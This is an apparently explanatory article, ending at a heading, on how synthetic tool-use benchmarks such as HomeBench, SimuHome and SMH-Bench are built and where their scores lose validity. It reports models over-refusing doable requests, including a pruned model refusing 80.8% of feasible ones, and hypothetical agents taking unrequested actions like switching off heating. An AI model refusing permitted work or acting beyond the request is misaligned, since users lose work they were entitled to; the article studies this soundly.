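# How synthetic benchmarks for LLM tool use are built, and what limits their validity

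## What a synthetic tool-use benchmark is and what its score claims

A tool-use benchmark is a standard test of how well a large language model (LLM) operates external software and devices, such as a shop's order database, a calendar or a home heating system. In a synthetic benchmark, programs imitate the devices and databases, language models write many of the requests and sometimes play the user, and an automatic check decides whether each task succeeded. Each model usually receives a single score. *SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 22 models on 2,560 simulated tasks in homes, cars and phones. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a Pass@1 score of 88.8%. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. Companies and regulators rely on such scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) lists deployment decisions,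 safety certifications and claims of legal compliance among the things people use them to justify.

### From a request to a changed state

Suppose someone says, "Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%." A language model produces only text, so it cannot dim the lamp itself, but it can write a *tool call*, a structured command that names a function and its arguments, such as `set_brightness(device="bedroom_lamp_1", value=20)`. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model writes this request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model can read it.

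One call is rarely enough, because the model starts without a list of the lamps. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it issues tool calls, reads the results and chooses its next step. In SynthDCB the agent starts with the request and a few general functions for finding and inspecting devices. It lists the devices, finds the bedroom lamp, reads which functions the lamp offers and what arguments they take, and then issues the command. It can query the lamp to confirm the change before calling the function that ends the session. Zhu and colleagues cap the loop at 20 turns.

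On the other side of the loop sits the *simulated environment*, the software that stands in for the real home. The lamp is a *virtual device*, a program object with properties (brightness, on or off) and functions the agent can call. The values of everything in the environment at one moment make up its *state*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, write the effect of a tool call on a database as a function:

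(s, a) → (s′, o)

The current state s and the call a together produce a new state s′ and an observation o, the reply the agent receives. For the lamp, the brightness might be 70 in s and 20 in s′, and o might be a confirmation message. The agent never sees s directly and has to work from the replies.

The benchmark scores the attempt against a *goal*, the recorded outcome that the task demands. Here, the goal is for Bedroom Lamp 1 to have a brightness of 20. The agent sees only the *instruction*, a natural-language request that should express the goal but may not match it exactly. SynthDCB words its instructions in eight styles. For the lamp, these range from "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%" to "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer", but the goal is still a brightness of 20 when the wording is vaguer.

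Some goals require more than changing a device setting. A request to cool the bedroom to 22 °C before 22:00 is satisfied only if the room reaches that temperature in time, so the environment has to simulate heat and a clock. Other goals are answers to questions. For an *infeasible request*, such as one about a lamp that the home does not contain, the goal is for the agent to recognise and report the problem. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home benchmark, defines a full task as (H₀, u, C, M, g), where H₀ is the home's initial state, u is the user's request, C is the dialogue so far, M is stored memory about the user, and g is the goal.

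### Why builders simulate

A real test home is expensive and slow to reset. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that waiting in real time rules out large-scale testing of scheduled tasks. For example, checking whether an agent turns on the kitchen light when the dishwasher finishes means waiting for the dishwasher to finish. Mistakes also do more harm outside a simulation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of test environments, cites safety risks and data privacy alongside cost.

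Live web services need no hardware, but they change. The best-documented case is ToolBench. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, using 16,464 real application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions that one program offers to others. Less than a year later, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the APIs for *StableToolBench* and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the rest had become unavailable, and some refused authorisation. When they reran four of the original methods with the original settings, all four did worse than in the published results. Scores also fell when they deliberately disabled a growing share of the working tools. Scores on such a benchmark therefore depend on whether the services still work as well as on the model's skill.

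Unstable APIs may be a weaker reason to simulate tools than they used to be. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) uses tools that share the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and software, and presents them as a stable alternative to simulated APIs. This addresses interfaces that break, but it doesn't prevent an agent from making mistakes such as emailing the wrong person.

Human testers are the other expense. Caban calls real human interaction expensive and slow at the scale of an evaluation. The cost of writing dialogues alone gives some idea of the expense. In *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), each hand-annotated dialogue took two annotators and two checkers and cost $8 on average, while dialogues generated by language models for training data cost $0.10 each.

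Builders give up a real environment in exchange for repeatability. SimuHome advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the same starting state and actions always produce the same outcome, so two models can be tested in the same home. The simulator can also skip ahead to the end of a dishwasher cycle. The agent may still vary between runs, as may a language model playing the user, but the builder can measure this variation by restoring the starting state and running the task again.

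They also get answers that are known in advance. Seo and colleagues first choose a goal that the simulated devices can reach, then have a language model write a request for it. Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to fix a correct solution for each request, because they used live services whose replies changed over time and there were many possible routes to an answer. They used a language model as the judge instead.

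The gain in scale came later, because building simulations by hand is also slow. API-Bank's 73 functions took senior engineers 98 person-days. SynthDCB's device models, with 1,166 functions, took under two hours of computing and cost about $120 in language-model use. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, since Zhu and colleagues aimed for broad coverage of device capabilities rather than production-ready code.

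### How the benchmarks developed

In April 2023, API-Bank gave models executable functions backed by databases and checked whether a model's calls had the same effects as the annotators' calls. Its dialogues were fixed in advance. ToolBench followed in July, covering a wider range of APIs and using instructions that ChatGPT wrote from the documentation of sampled APIs. Guo and colleagues repaired ToolBench in March 2024 by turning part of it into a simulation that stores saved replies and uses a language model to invent a reply when neither the store nor the real service can supply one.

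τ-bench, in June 2024, made the conversation live. A language model plays a customer who reveals details as the talk proceeds, the agent has to follow a written company policy, and the score depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. AppWorld, from the same year, widened the environment. *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes it as nine simulated everyday apps with 457 APIs, filled with the digital lives of about 100 fictitious people, in which an agent can write and run code without spending anyone's money. ToolSandbox, which Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, first circulated in 2024, added hidden dependencies between tools. Sending a message fails while the phone's cellular service is off, and the service will not switch on in low-battery mode. The user mentions none of this,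 so the agent has to work it out from the error messages.

Device benchmarks then took up the same ideas. HomeBench (2025) compared models' smart-home commands with stored correct ones. SimuHome, later in 2025, added physical consequences and time. Its 17 types of device, modelled on the Matter standard used by real smart-home products, gradually change a room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality. In 2026, SMH-Bench made dialogue history and user memory part of the task. In SynthDCB, also from 2026, a language model does most of the construction, writing the specifications and much of the code for 114 classes of device.

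Despite these differences, the benchmarks are built in much the same way. Builders make an environment, generate tasks with goals, and write the goals out as instructions. If the task is a conversation, they also set up a *user simulator*, a language model prompted to play the person who talks with the agent. Quality control should catch impossible or mislabelled tasks; one common method is to run a *reference solution*, a stored sequence of tool calls known to reach the goal. Finally, a scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each stage can introduce errors that are not visible in the final percentage.

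### From a score to a claim

Someone who reads 88.8% and concludes that the model would run a household well has made several inferences at once:

success recorded → task accomplished → ability present → good performance when deployed

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which offers benchmark builders a checklist, names the conditions on the first two arrows. *Outcome validity*, the condition on the step from record to accomplishment, requires that the scorer report success if and only if the agent accomplished the task. A scorer that reads only the lamp's brightness would pass an agent that dimmed the lamp and also switched off the heating. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scorer. An agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still leave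 the database in the correct state.

Errors in the other direction are harder to classify. On SynthDCB tasks that ask for a list of matching items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.3%. In 129 of its 132 failed attempts, the answer contained the correct list plus one extra item, because the agent had also reported an intermediate lookup. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a misreading of the output requirements. The score is fair if the ability being tested includes following the answer format, but badly misleading if it is only finding the right devices.

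*Task validity* governs the step from accomplishment to ability: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. If the lamp happens to start at 20%, an agent that does nothing succeeds. If the instruction asks for "a little dimmer" and the hidden goal is 20%, a perfectly able agent may choose 40% and fail. (SynthDCB's main test uses the ordinary conversational wording, so vague instructions of this kind do not affect the 88.8%.)

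Meeting both conditions supports a claim only about the tasks in the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for treating a score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. With 2,560 independent tasks, chance would move a score of 88.8% by little more than one percentage point either way. But SynthDCB draws its test tasks from a pool of 30,309 that its builders' own software generated from 130 simulated worlds. The small margin of error therefore applies to how the model would do on more tasks from that pool, not to how it would do on what people ask for at home.

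For the score to bear on deployment, the benchmark also needs coverage and transfer. *Coverage* is the share of real device functions, requests or situations that its tasks represent. *Transfer* is how well results in the simulation predict results with real users and systems. These correspond roughly to what psychologists call content validity and predictive validity, and a benchmark can have one without the other. For example, its tasks might match real requests closely while its simulated lamps respond faster and more reliably than real ones. Evidence on transfer is scarce across the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 53.4% presented some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Zhu and colleagues state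 that results on SynthDCB do not establish readiness for real-world autonomous device control.

Weaknesses at each stage of a benchmark compound. Caban models this as a product, V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors are the validity of the generated tasks, of the simulated users and surroundings, and of the judging. A benchmark that loses 30%, 20% and 25% of its valid signal at these stages keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and could not put a number on the judging factor for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. The formula is best read as a reason to expect losses to accumulate, because we cannot yet use it to calculate their size for a particular benchmark.

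How much this matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that one failed step can undermine such an argument, but they also show that a more modest conclusion can survive. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the same recipe, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. The ImageNet result alone cannot establish that device benchmarks behave the same way, but if they do, a developer could rely on the ranking to choose between two models. A manufacturer deciding whether to let an agent operate door locks would still need to know the actual failure rate.

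## One benchmark from start to finish: HomeBench

HomeBench is a useful benchmark to follow in detail because its method is simple and its builders published their prompts, some of their code and many example requests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, describe it as the first smart-home dataset to combine infeasible requests with requests that involve several devices. It contains 173,647 instructions for 100 simulated homes. We can trace two of them through the whole process:

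- "Set the brightness of the light on the balcony to 50." The correct answer is `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)`.
- "Pause the media player in the living room." The correct answer is `error_input`, because this home cannot do it.

### Building the homes

Li and colleagues began with 15 common types of device, including lights, air conditioners, robot vacuums and scent diffusers, and collected the functions that smart-home platforms offer for each. They wrote the devices as Python classes, or templates for program objects. A light, for example, can have functions to turn it on, turn it off, and set its brightness and colour. To reflect differences between real products, they limited some devices to essential functions and gave others a random selection of extra ones.

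They then designed 12 kinds of room and wrote rules for what each could contain. Their published code for a living room always adds a light. It then randomly picks either an air conditioner or a heater and a fan, picks either a humidifier or a dehumidifier, and makes further random draws for curtains, an air purifier, a media player and so on. Anything left out goes onto a separate list. Each finished home has at least 47 devices of at least 10 types. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026), which describes a later smart-home system trained and tested on an adapted HomeBench, reports about 140 available actions per home.

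For our two examples, the balcony receives a light with adjustable brightness, and the living room's media player lands on the absent list. (The player could also be present but lack a pause function, which would give the same answer.)

The absent list largely determines what HomeBench counts as infeasible. Li and colleagues justify testing infeasible requests by pointing to users who are drunk or misspeak, but their program picks the missing devices at random. People usually know whether they have a media player in the living room, and someone who misspeaks may well name a device that does exist. HomeBench's requests are also infeasible for only two reasons, a missing device or a missing function. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a benchmark of requests that a home voice assistant should turn down, has 13 categories of invalid request, labelled by hand. A good score on HomeBench's infeasible requests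 shows that a model can check a request against an inventory, but it is weaker evidence that the model would catch the mistakes people make.

### From tool calls to sentences

Since the homes are programs, Li and colleagues could list every possible tool call, including `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)`. For infeasible requests, they reversed the rules and generated calls to absent devices or missing functions, such as `living_room.media_player.pause()`. They therefore had each goal before its instruction. HomeBench records the goal as the correct call, or as `error_input` if the call is infeasible.

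Li and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 to turn the calls into sentences. They gave it two examples and asked for direct, colloquial commands without politeness. They had compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Qwen-72B and human writers, using 200 instructions from each, and judged GPT-3.5's sentences about as good as the human ones. GPT-3.5 took about two minutes and cost less than 50 cents, while the human writers took nearly four hours and cost about $25.

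Despite the request for colloquial language, the sentences are much more precise than everyday speech. Masood and colleagues found that the sentences almost always name the room, the device, the operation and the value. They had GPT-5 reword most of the requests and tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, without further training. It got 78.8% of requests right in the original wording and 42.4% in a more colloquial wording that still named the device, room and value. The two wordings were tested on different requests, so wording probably explains much of the gap but may not explain all of it.

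Relative changes cause a different problem. In one published example, a media player's volume is 28, the user asks to decrease it by "3 percent", and the stored answer is 25. HomeBench treats a percent as one point on the scale. Three percent of 28 is 0.84, so a model that applied the instruction literally would choose 27 and fail. This is a failure of task validity, because the model's interpretation and arithmetic would both be correct.

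For multi-device requests, Li and colleagues drew calls at random from the feasible and infeasible pools and had GPT-3.5 combine up to ten of them into one sentence. One resulting request is to cool the guest bedroom, turn off the study lights, lower the volume on the balcony, adjust a dehumidifier in the master bedroom and heat the bathroom. It's hard to imagine anyone saying this. Real requests for several devices usually have a common purpose, such as leaving the house, which a model could use to work out what the person wants. Random combinations mostly test whether the model can handle a long list without mistakes.

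### Checking the data

For each home, Li and colleagues sampled 10% of the instructions and scored them on fluency, semantic alignment (whether the instruction fits the home's rooms and devices) and action consistency (whether the sentence matches the stored call). If the sample included our balcony request, they would check whether it reads naturally, whether the balcony has a dimmable light and whether the sentence asks for 50. For the media player request, they would have to confirm that the home cannot carry it out.

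Any mismatch meant a score of zero. Li and colleagues accepted a home's data if the sampled instructions scored above 4, and repeated the process until they had 100 homes. They do not say whether people or a language model did the scoring. The other 90% of the instructions had no such check.

Some errors got through. Masood and colleagues started with 15,476 test requests and dropped 1,310 (8.5%) because the stored answers were inconsistent. They had already reworded most of the requests, which may have caused some of the inconsistencies. But the faults they describe in the wider dataset include calls to undefined functions and values outside a device's range, which are mistakes in the original answers.

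### What the test set contains

Li and colleagues used about 80% of the instructions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table shows the composition of the test set and GPT-4o's success rates with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of instruction | Test requests | Share of test set | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device, feasible | 6,187 | 35.6% | 46.74% | 74.25% |
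| One device, infeasible | 6,765 | 39.0% | 79.07% | 87.10% |
| Several devices, all feasible | 245 | 1.4% | 13.88% | 45.71% |
| Several devices, all infeasible | 97 | 0.6% | 0.00% | 61.86% |
| Several devices, mixed | 4,072 | 23.4% | 2.09% | 23.35% |
| All | 17,366 | 100% | 48.14% | 66.85% |

Almost 63% of the requests contain at least one part that the home cannot carry out, which would be a remarkable rate of failure in a real home. Li and colleagues defend two features of the mix, but only with general arguments. They cite cognitive load theory to explain why most requests involve a single device, arguing that people prefer repeating one kind of task to doing several different ones at once. They say few requests are entirely infeasible because a random combination is more likely to mix feasible and infeasible parts.

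The argument from probability holds for Li and colleagues' generator. If half the pool is infeasible and a request combines six calls drawn at random, the chance that all six are infeasible is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. But people don't choose their requests at random, so we can't infer from this how often each type of request occurs in a home. Only usage logs could show that, and Li and colleagues provide none.

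*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) used HomeBench alongside a private set of smart-home dialogues from Amazon, which has a very different mix of requests. Of the Amazon test requests, 66.6% needed one action on one device, 29.4% involved several actions or devices or needed clarification, and 3.9% depended on earlier conversation. None fell into the paper's infeasible or partly feasible categories. Amazon may have selected these dialogues for its own purposes, so they are not a reliable picture of home use either. A model's overall HomeBench score is an average over the five request types, so a different mix would change it.

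### The 0.0% result

To test a model, Li and colleagues put the current state of every device and a list of all available functions into the prompt. The model answers once, instead of making calls and reading the replies in a loop as an agent would. It has to write its tool calls inside curly brackets, with `error_input` for anything infeasible.

A request counts as a success only if every part of this output matches the stored answer. Li and colleagues also report an F1 score, which gives partial credit:

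F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's calls that are correct, and R is the share of the required calls that it produced. HomeBench doesn't check whether the calls change the state of a virtual device, such as a light's brightness, whereas *SMH-Bench* checks the state after the calls have run.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, though newer ones have since overtaken them all. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 74.44%, when the prompt included four worked examples. In the abstract, they highlighted GPT-4o's score of 0.0% on requests that involve several devices and can't be carried out on any of them. They took this as evidence that leading models could not handle such requests, even with worked examples and other help.

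HomeBench's own results make that explanation hard to accept. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 60 of the same 97 requests (61.86%). The examples more likely taught it the expected format than made it much better at reading device lists.

The scorer requires one `error_input` for each infeasible part. The basic prompt tells the model to output `error_input` for missing devices and attributes, but not to repeat it for each one. A model that recognised the whole request as impossible and wrote `error_input` only once would therefore fail.

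GPT-4o's partial credit fits this explanation. Its F1 score on these requests was 55.19% despite a success rate of zero. The requests involve 2.3 devices on average, so a model that always wrote a single `error_input` would have 100% precision, about 43% recall, an F1 score of about 61% and a success rate of zero. GPT-4o also rejected 79.07% of infeasible single-device requests under the same prompt, so it should sometimes detect two missing devices in one request. One of the four examples was a mixed request whose answer had a separate `error_input` for each infeasible part, which would have made the convention clear. This explanation is an inference from the totals, not from GPT-4o's individual answers, but I can't see another that fits them as well.

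Smaller models failed even with the same four examples. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.00% and rejected only 14.07% of infeasible single-device requests. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SAGE, an existing smart-home agent, running on this model. Given a HomeBench request to set the store room's dehumidifier to 0, the agent adjusted the dehumidifier in the study. The correct answer was `error_input`.

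Newer models do much better. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five large models without training them for the task. The models scored between 65% and 85% on the all-infeasible requests and between 54% and 75% on the all-feasible ones. There are only 97 all-infeasible requests, so one answer changes the score on them by about one percentage point, and small differences between models mean little.

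A model can also score high on infeasible requests by refusing too often. Li and colleagues found this by accident when they tried to shorten the prompt by giving Qwen only the rooms that a search step had picked out. For 74.49% of single-device requests, the search returned no useful information about the device's state. Qwen's scores fell on feasible requests but rose on infeasible ones, since a model that cannot find a relevant device tends to answer `error_input`. Zhang and colleagues saw a more extreme case after halving the size of a small model, which then withheld action on 99.9% of infeasible requests but also refused 80.8% of feasible ones.

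Mixed requests involve 6.2 devices on average, which is enough to explain the low scores on them, even if combining feasible and infeasible parts adds no special difficulty. With four examples, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 78.98% on these requests but completed only 23.35% of them. If a model gets each part right 79% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all of them right about 0.79^6.2, or 23%, of the time.

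### Where GPT-4o went wrong

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors into three types. Their counts match the run with four worked examples, in which GPT-4o failed 5,757 requests. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a multi-device request can contain several errors.

The most common type, at 43.39%, was the "in-context attention error", in which GPT-4o missed something in the prompt, such as a device's current setting or the absence of a device. The volume request described earlier is one of the published examples. GPT-4o set the volume to 20, which is wrong on any reading of "3 percent". But the instruction refers to the media player on the balcony, and the stored answer changes the one in the living room. Unless this is a misprint, the stored answer is also wrong.

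In 27.93% of the failed requests, GPT-4o rejected something the home could do, which Li and colleagues call "unfaithfulness". In their example, the user asks for the bedroom light at 50% while it is off. GPT-4o answers `error_input`, but the stored answer sets the brightness.

The remaining type, the "key error", appeared in 34.39% of failed requests. Li and colleagues define it as output that does not follow the required format. In their example, the user asks to set the guest bedroom's heating to fan-only mode. GPT-4o wrote `guest_bedroom.heating.set_mode("fan_only")`, which differs from the stored answer, `guest_bedroom.heating.set_mode(fan_only)`, only in its quotation marks. Python normally requires quotation marks around text, and the prompt describes this argument as text. None of the published worked examples includes a text value, so GPT-4o had no example of the expected format to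 follow.

This is a failure of outcome validity, because GPT-4o chose the right room, device, function and value. On feasible single-device requests, key errors account for 668 of its 1,593 failures. If all 668 were as harmless as the published example, its success rate on these requests would rise from 74.25% to about 85%. That is an upper limit, because other key errors may have been calls that no device could run.

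One of the worked examples misspells the air conditioner's name as `air_conditione`, and a model that copied this spelling would fail. The misspelling was still in the prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduced in 2026.

### The limits its builders state

Li and colleagues acknowledge that HomeBench is only in English and ignores differences between brands. They consider the second limitation minor because they believe that changing the device names would usually be enough to tell brands apart.

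Later evidence suggests that brands matter more than this. Masood and colleagues kept HomeBench's requests but changed how the home's commands were written, for instance by using another smart-home platform's style or adding a manufacturer's prefix to each function. Qwen3.5-4B, again without further training, got 30.5% of these requests right, compared with 49.5% on their main test set. The two sets contain different selections of requests, so the comparison is rough. But a model that can control one manufacturer's lamp may have trouble with another manufacturer's lamp that does the same things.

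## Simulated devices and environments written as code

HomeBench compares a model's commands with stored ones but never runs them. Finding out what a command does requires a simulated environment that can run it. SMH-Bench, SimuHome and SynthDCB each have one written as ordinary program code, so their builders can work out in advance what a command will do in a given state.

### The formal model

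The formula (s, a) → (s′, o) combines two rules. For any state s and permitted action a, a transition rule T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), and an observation rule O gives what the agent sees afterwards, o = O(s′, a). The environment is *partially observable* when O returns only part of the state. For example, an agent that dims a lamp learns nothing about the heater in the same room unless it makes another call.

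*SMH-Bench* gives the state of a home at turn t as

H_t = (R, D, φ, X_t, S)

Here R is the set of rooms, D is the set of devices, φ records which room each device is in, X_t holds the devices' current settings and readings, and S lists the functions each device offers. Only X has a subscript t, so an agent can dim a lamp but can't move it to another room. The transition rule is H_{t+1} = T(H_t, a), so the home changes only when the agent acts.

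SynthDCB needs a longer formula because its worlds also change between actions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, write it as

(W_{t+1}, E_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = Simulator(W_t, E_t, A_t)

W is the world, including its clock. A is the list of calls the agent issues in one round, and O is the set of replies. The extra term, E, holds the effects under way, so an air conditioner can keep cooling a room after the agent's call has finished.

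### HomeEnv

HomeEnv is the simulator behind *SMH-Bench*, which a team led by the appliance maker Midea released in June 2026. When an agent issues a command, HomeEnv checks that the device has the requested function, then checks the arguments against the permitted types, ranges and options. If the command is valid, HomeEnv updates the device; otherwise it rejects the command and leaves the home unchanged.

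One published example is a floor-standing air conditioner that accepts target temperatures from 18 to 30 °C. HomeEnv would reject a request for 35 °C. For a valid request, it runs a single line of code:

`self.target_temperature = target_temperature`

This line stores the new setting but doesn't change the room's temperature, which is a separate value. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks also lists SMH-Bench as having no environmental dynamics. The code doesn't check whether the air conditioner is on, so an agent could set its target to 22 °C even though it is off in the example.

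This is enough to test whether an agent picks the right device and setting, and it makes the result easy to verify. HomeEnv is more demanding in the size of its homes, which average 5.5 devices in the simple setting and 35 in the medium one. The complex setting has 135 devices of 17 types in 31 rooms, some of them nested, such as a bathroom inside a bedroom. But all 220 complex tasks take place in the same home, so any peculiarity of its layout affects them all.

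*SMH-Bench* reports that models do worse as homes grow. With a summary of the home in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in the complex one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. These figures probably cover only some of the tasks, because Gemini's overall score in the same setting was 83.5%, lower than both of its scores here. A decline is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

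### Showing the agent the home or making it look

HomeBench is a static design because its prompt contains the whole home. In an interactive design, the agent has to call functions to find out what it needs. *SMH-Bench* tested 13 models both ways on the same 1,100 tasks. In the static version, the model received a summary of the whole home, while in the interactive version it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices.

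Eleven of the 13 models scored higher in the interactive version, although they began with less information. For some the difference was negligible, but Qwen3.5-9B rose from 49.2% to 64.3%. The biggest gains came on ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that a room is too dark, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%. Scores often fell on automations, such as a rule to turn on a light when a sensor detects movement. GPT-5.4 dropped from 65.3% to 49.3% on these. SMH-Bench attributes the declines to errors that accumulate over several steps.

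The two versions differ in what the agent can see at the start, and also in whether it can try something, read the reply and correct itself. *VehicleWorld* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effects of these differences because it gave agents several turns with feedback in both of its conditions. It simulates a car interior with 30 modules, 250 functions and 680 properties. In one condition, the agent could search for functions but learned about the car's state only from the replies to its calls. In the other, it received the state directly and wrote code to change it.

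Average accuracy was 51.1% without the full state and 61.5% with it. Accuracy is the share of properties needing a change that the agent changed correctly, a more lenient measure than the share of tasks completed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o gained less than one. Some of the improvement may have come from having agents write code instead of calling functions, since Yang and colleagues made that change at the same time.

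The two studies suggest that agents benefit both from seeing the state and from being able to correct themselves. A static benchmark shows the model the state but doesn't let it correct itself, so its score could be higher or lower than the same model would get as an agent in the same home.

### SimuHome's clock and physics

In SimuHome, the home keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. Each type of device combines *clusters*, the Matter standard's term for groups of related properties and commands. An air conditioner, for instance, has clusters for power, fan control and temperature. Seo and colleagues implement this part of Matter but leave out the parts that secure the connection and admit new devices to a network.

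Commands can depend on one another. An air conditioner must be on before the agent can change its fan speed, and an agent that gets the order wrong receives an error. SimuHome follows the same rules when it creates a starting state. It begins with everything off, issues random commands in a permitted order, and then moves the clock forward so that the devices have time to affect the rooms.

SimuHome calls each of its 0.1-second steps a *tick*. At every tick the simulator moves appliances such as washing machines through their cycles, updates the conditions in each room, and starts any scheduled commands that are due. Temperature changes in two steps:

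T̃ = T + (sum of the devices' effects)

T_next = T̃ + α × Δt × (b − T̃)

The first line adds up the devices' effects, so two air conditioners cool the room twice as much per tick as one. The second pulls the room back towards its baseline b, the temperature it would settle at with no device running. Δt is 0.1 seconds, and α, which sets the strength of the pull, is 0.0002 for temperature.

Consider a bedroom at 26 °C with a baseline of 28 °C, and a request to cool it to 22 °C. The equations leave the cooling rate to the device's settings, so assume that the air conditioner removes 0.0005 °C per tick, or 0.3 °C per minute. The first tick gives

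T̃ = 26 − 0.0005 = 25.9995

T_next = 25.9995 + 0.0002 × 0.1 × (28 − 25.9995) ≈ 25.99954

The pull towards the baseline cancels 0.00004 °C of the cooling. The pull grows as the room gets colder, and by 22 °C it cancels 0.00012 °C per tick, almost a quarter of the cooling. Repeating the calculation shows that one air conditioner takes 15.9 minutes to bring the room to 22 °C, compared with 13.3 minutes without the pull. Two air conditioners take 7.3 minutes, so an agent with only ten minutes to cool the room would have to turn on both.

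Humidity and dust follow the same equations with a larger α, 0.01 for humidity and 0.1 for dust. These values make both return to the baseline oddly fast. Once the devices are off, half of the remaining gap closes in about 69 seconds for humidity and 7 seconds for dust, compared with about 58 minutes for temperature. An air purifier would therefore lose half of its benefit within seconds of being turned off.

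The simulator handles light differently, recalculating it from scratch at each tick. A dimmable lamp adds light in proportion to its level, up to 500 lux, so at 20% it adds about 100 lux.

Seo and colleagues describe the equations as a simplified model for testing agents, not an accurate physical simulation. The unrealistic rates probably don't distort SimuHome's scores much, because none of its goals requires a room to reach a particular temperature or humidity. When a user complains that a room is sticky, the humidity only has to fall. Other goals concern device settings, current readings or whether the agent recognises an infeasible request. The rates would matter much more in a benchmark that set a target temperature and a deadline, as some SynthDCB tasks do.

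### Which SimuHome tasks proved hardest

Seo and colleagues tested 18 models on 600 tasks. The table gives the success rates of GPT-4.1 and of GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering. Each rate is based on 50 tasks, so one task is worth two percentage points.

| Type of task | Example | GPT-4.1, feasible | GPT-4.1, infeasible | GPT-5.1, feasible | GPT-5.1, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
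| Reporting a reading | How humid is the kitchen? | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Inferring a need | The living room feels sticky | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Explicit control | Set the air purifier's fan to 100% | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Scheduling by time | Turn off the lights in ten minutes | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Scheduling by event | Turn off the lights when the dishwasher finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
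| Coordinating appliances | Make the dishwasher and washer finish together | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

Coordinating appliances was the hardest type of task for GPT-5.1 and the hardest type of feasible task for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 was much better than GPT-4.1 at noticing contradictory times, such as when a user asks for something "in eight minutes" and gives a clock time that does not match. But it took about two minutes each on most of the feasible scheduling tasks, compared with less than 30 seconds for GPT-4.1, and that is longer than most people would wait for a light to turn on. Both models are now old, and newer ones would need fresh baselines because Seo and colleagues have since upgraded the simulator and regenerated the tasks. They warn that results from the current version may not match the published ones.

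SimuHome's design accounts for some of the difficulty of scheduling. When an agent sends an invalid command for immediate execution, it gets an error and can try again. Across four models, more than 40% of the successes at explicit control came after at least one such error. When an agent schedules a command, SimuHome confirms only that it has stored the command, and it doesn't notify the agent if the command later fails.

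To measure the effect of this missing feedback, Seo and colleagues took the scheduling tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed and had a simulated user report that the device was not in the expected state. GPT-4.1 then fixed 15 of 25 failures in scheduling by time, 15 of 27 in scheduling by event and 22 of 33 in coordinating appliances. Adding these to its original successes would give success rates of 80%, 76% and 78%, close to its 84% for explicit control. When asked instead to check its own schedule, GPT-4.1 fixed only 2, 5 and 0 failures, respectively.

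So GPT-4.1 could often produce a correct schedule once it was told the first was wrong, but it mostly couldn't detect the mistake itself. Seo and colleagues treat the higher rates as an upper bound, since those rates depend on someone noticing every failure as soon as it happens. A person would quickly notice if the lights stayed on, but might take hours to notice that a dishwasher hadn't run as scheduled.

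Simulating time in detail can also create failures. When GPT-4.1 had to infer a need from a feasible request, it often told dimmable lights to change gradually over two or three seconds. The simulator checked the result immediately and marked it as a failure. When Seo and colleagues allowed three more seconds, the success rate rose from 44% to 62%. They count the original results as errors because the users had not asked for a gradual change. But a person who wanted more light would have been satisfied, so this looks more like a failure of outcome validity.

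### How SynthDCB generates its devices

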